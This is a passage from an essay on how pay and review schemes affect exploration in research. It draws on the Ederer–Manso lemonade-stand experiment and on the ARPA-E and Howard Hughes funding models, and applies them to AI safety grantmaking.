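Participants began with a letter from the previous manager, who recommended a good recipe for the business district but had never tried another location. The most profitable stand was at the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade. Participants who moved there without changing the recipe did worse at first, so they had to experiment before the move raised their profits.

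Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to five pay schemes. Payments were in francs, worth one cent each.

| Pay scheme | People | Choices away from the business district, rounds 1–10 | Selling at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round, whatever happens | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
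| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if total profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone it stops | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People who earned nothing for the first ten rounds explored the most and found the best location most often. They also made the highest average profit, 111 francs a round, compared with 96 for those who got a share of all their profits. Adding a threat to end the game removed the benefit, even though people could have met the 800-franc threshold without leaving the business district. A small payment for those who failed seemed to restore some of it. But the last column leaves out people whose game ended early. When everyone is counted at round ten, the difference between the last two schemes could easily be due to chance.

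Participants in the experiment also had a table for recording their choices and profits. About 82% of those who earned half of the later profits kept careful records, compared with 55% of those on a fixed wage. The fixed-wage group explored a fair amount, but less systematically. A researcher with a secure salary and no stake in the result may likewise try many things and learn little from them because nobody wrote down what happened.

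The pay scheme could have worked as a hint, because people who earn nothing for ten rounds may guess that they are supposed to experiment. Ederer and Manso therefore showed another 70 people two possible schemes and had them roll a die to decide which they got. Of those who rolled the scheme that ignored early profits, 69% still ended up at the school.

A more important limitation is that Ederer and Manso designed the game so that another location was better than the business district. If the business district had been best, the people who explored most would have done worst. Most new research ideas don't beat the existing method, and researchers can't know beforehand whether a better one exists. The experiment therefore shows how to get people to explore, but not how much a research team should explore.

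Its participants also played for about an hour and earned $24 on average, including $10 for turning up. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. As of March 2026, the repeat was still under way and due to finish in April. The existing evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Manso developed the model and co-wrote both the paper on the experiment and the Howard Hughes study.

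### Whether the findings conflict

Frequent checks don't have to mean frequent punishment, so ARPA-E's results don't necessarily conflict with the Howard Hughes results, which may seem to support leaving people alone. ARPA-E's directors usually responded to a missed milestone by changing it, and they ended perhaps one project in ten or fewer. This is close to Manso's recommendation to give people information early and judge them late.

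Howard Hughes was willing to stop funding people. At the rates for its first two reviews, about 39% of scientists would have lost their place by the end of a second term. This isn't directly comparable with ARPA-E's rate, because ARPA-E's projects end after a few years anyway, but it shows that Howard Hughes tolerated failure early on but not indefinitely. It also gave its scientists plenty of feedback.

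The two funders also reviewed different things. Howard Hughes was backing the scientist, so it could overlook a failed project because the scientist would start another. ARPA-E was backing the project, and if a battery design can't work, there is no reason to pay for two more years of it, however good the team is.

The kind of research matters too. Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue that ARPA-E's approach suits research with a defined mission on early-stage technologies, in fields where good ideas don't get enough support. A team building a battery can agree with ARPA-E on a target for its cost or how much energy it stores, and both can tell whether the team has reached it. Capecchi couldn't have set such targets as easily, because his reviewers doubted that the basic step in his work would ever happen.

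AI safety includes both kinds of work. A group building a tool to detect deceptive models can set quarterly targets and change them as it learns. Quarterly targets might have been of little use in MIRI's search for a new foundation for AI. Some AI safety funders support both kinds of project and could set different grant terms for each.

Close review at ARPA-E may still discourage exploration. A project that misses an important milestone can lose its funding, and a similar threat cut exploration almost in half in the lemonade experiment. ARPA-E's records don't show whether this happens to its teams, because they leave out the ideas that teams decided not to propose. A team might negotiate safe milestones, earn green ratings for three years and never try a better method. Directors can partly counteract this by choosing risky projects, but only for the risks they know about.

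A funder could reduce the problem by promising not to end a project in its first year except for dishonesty or complete inactivity, while still meeting the team every quarter. After that year, it could judge the project on what the team had learned. Green and Taylor's contract similarly guarantees funding until a set date. If the funders of the UK's Alignment Project ask for money back after the first missed milestone, other grantees will probably hear about it and choose safer milestones.

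Copying Howard Hughes would be difficult for a different reason. Its scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, and some AI companies expect their systems to transform research much sooner. A funder who shares this view can't wait five years to find out which grants worked. But AI research produces results faster than biology did in the 1990s, so a shorter period without judgement might be enough. A year would allow many experiments on language models, though nobody has tested whether a year without judgement would have a similar effect.

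### What a review costs

Whether close review is worthwhile also depends on how much research time it takes. Suppose an ARPA-E team spends ten working days on each quarterly review, including the report, the meeting and preparing the data, and a day of its time costs $800. Ten reviews over two and a half years would cost $80,000, or about 3.5% of an average award. ARPA-E's staff would also spend time on reviews, and a director with 20 projects who spent one day on each quarterly review would need 80 working days a year.

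Ending bad projects early might barely cover this cost. Suppose each project that ARPA-E ended had half its money left, or about $1.15 million. If ARPA-E ended 6% of projects, it saved about $65,000 per project funded, which is less than the reviews cost. Ending 11% saved about $123,000. At these rates, much of the value of quarterly reviews has to come from improving the projects that continue.

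Reviews can also delay work by making people wait. According to a 2018 GAO report, the US Energy Department reviewed ARPA-E's awards to check that they fit the administration's priorities. The uncertainty delayed projects and made it harder for the selected teams to find staff. This review wasn't about the teams' progress, but a slow progress review could do similar damage if a team can't hire until it knows the result. Howard Hughes's six-week decisions and two-year wind-down protect scientists from much of this.

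The simplest way for a small AI safety group to reduce its reporting work is to let the funder read documents the team already writes, such as its weekly updates and list of open questions, instead of a separate report. The funder would also hear about problems sooner. However, researchers who know a funder is reading may leave problems out of their updates, and then their own supervisor would find out later too. It would be safer to send the funder one update a month, chosen by the team lead, and discuss difficulties by phone.
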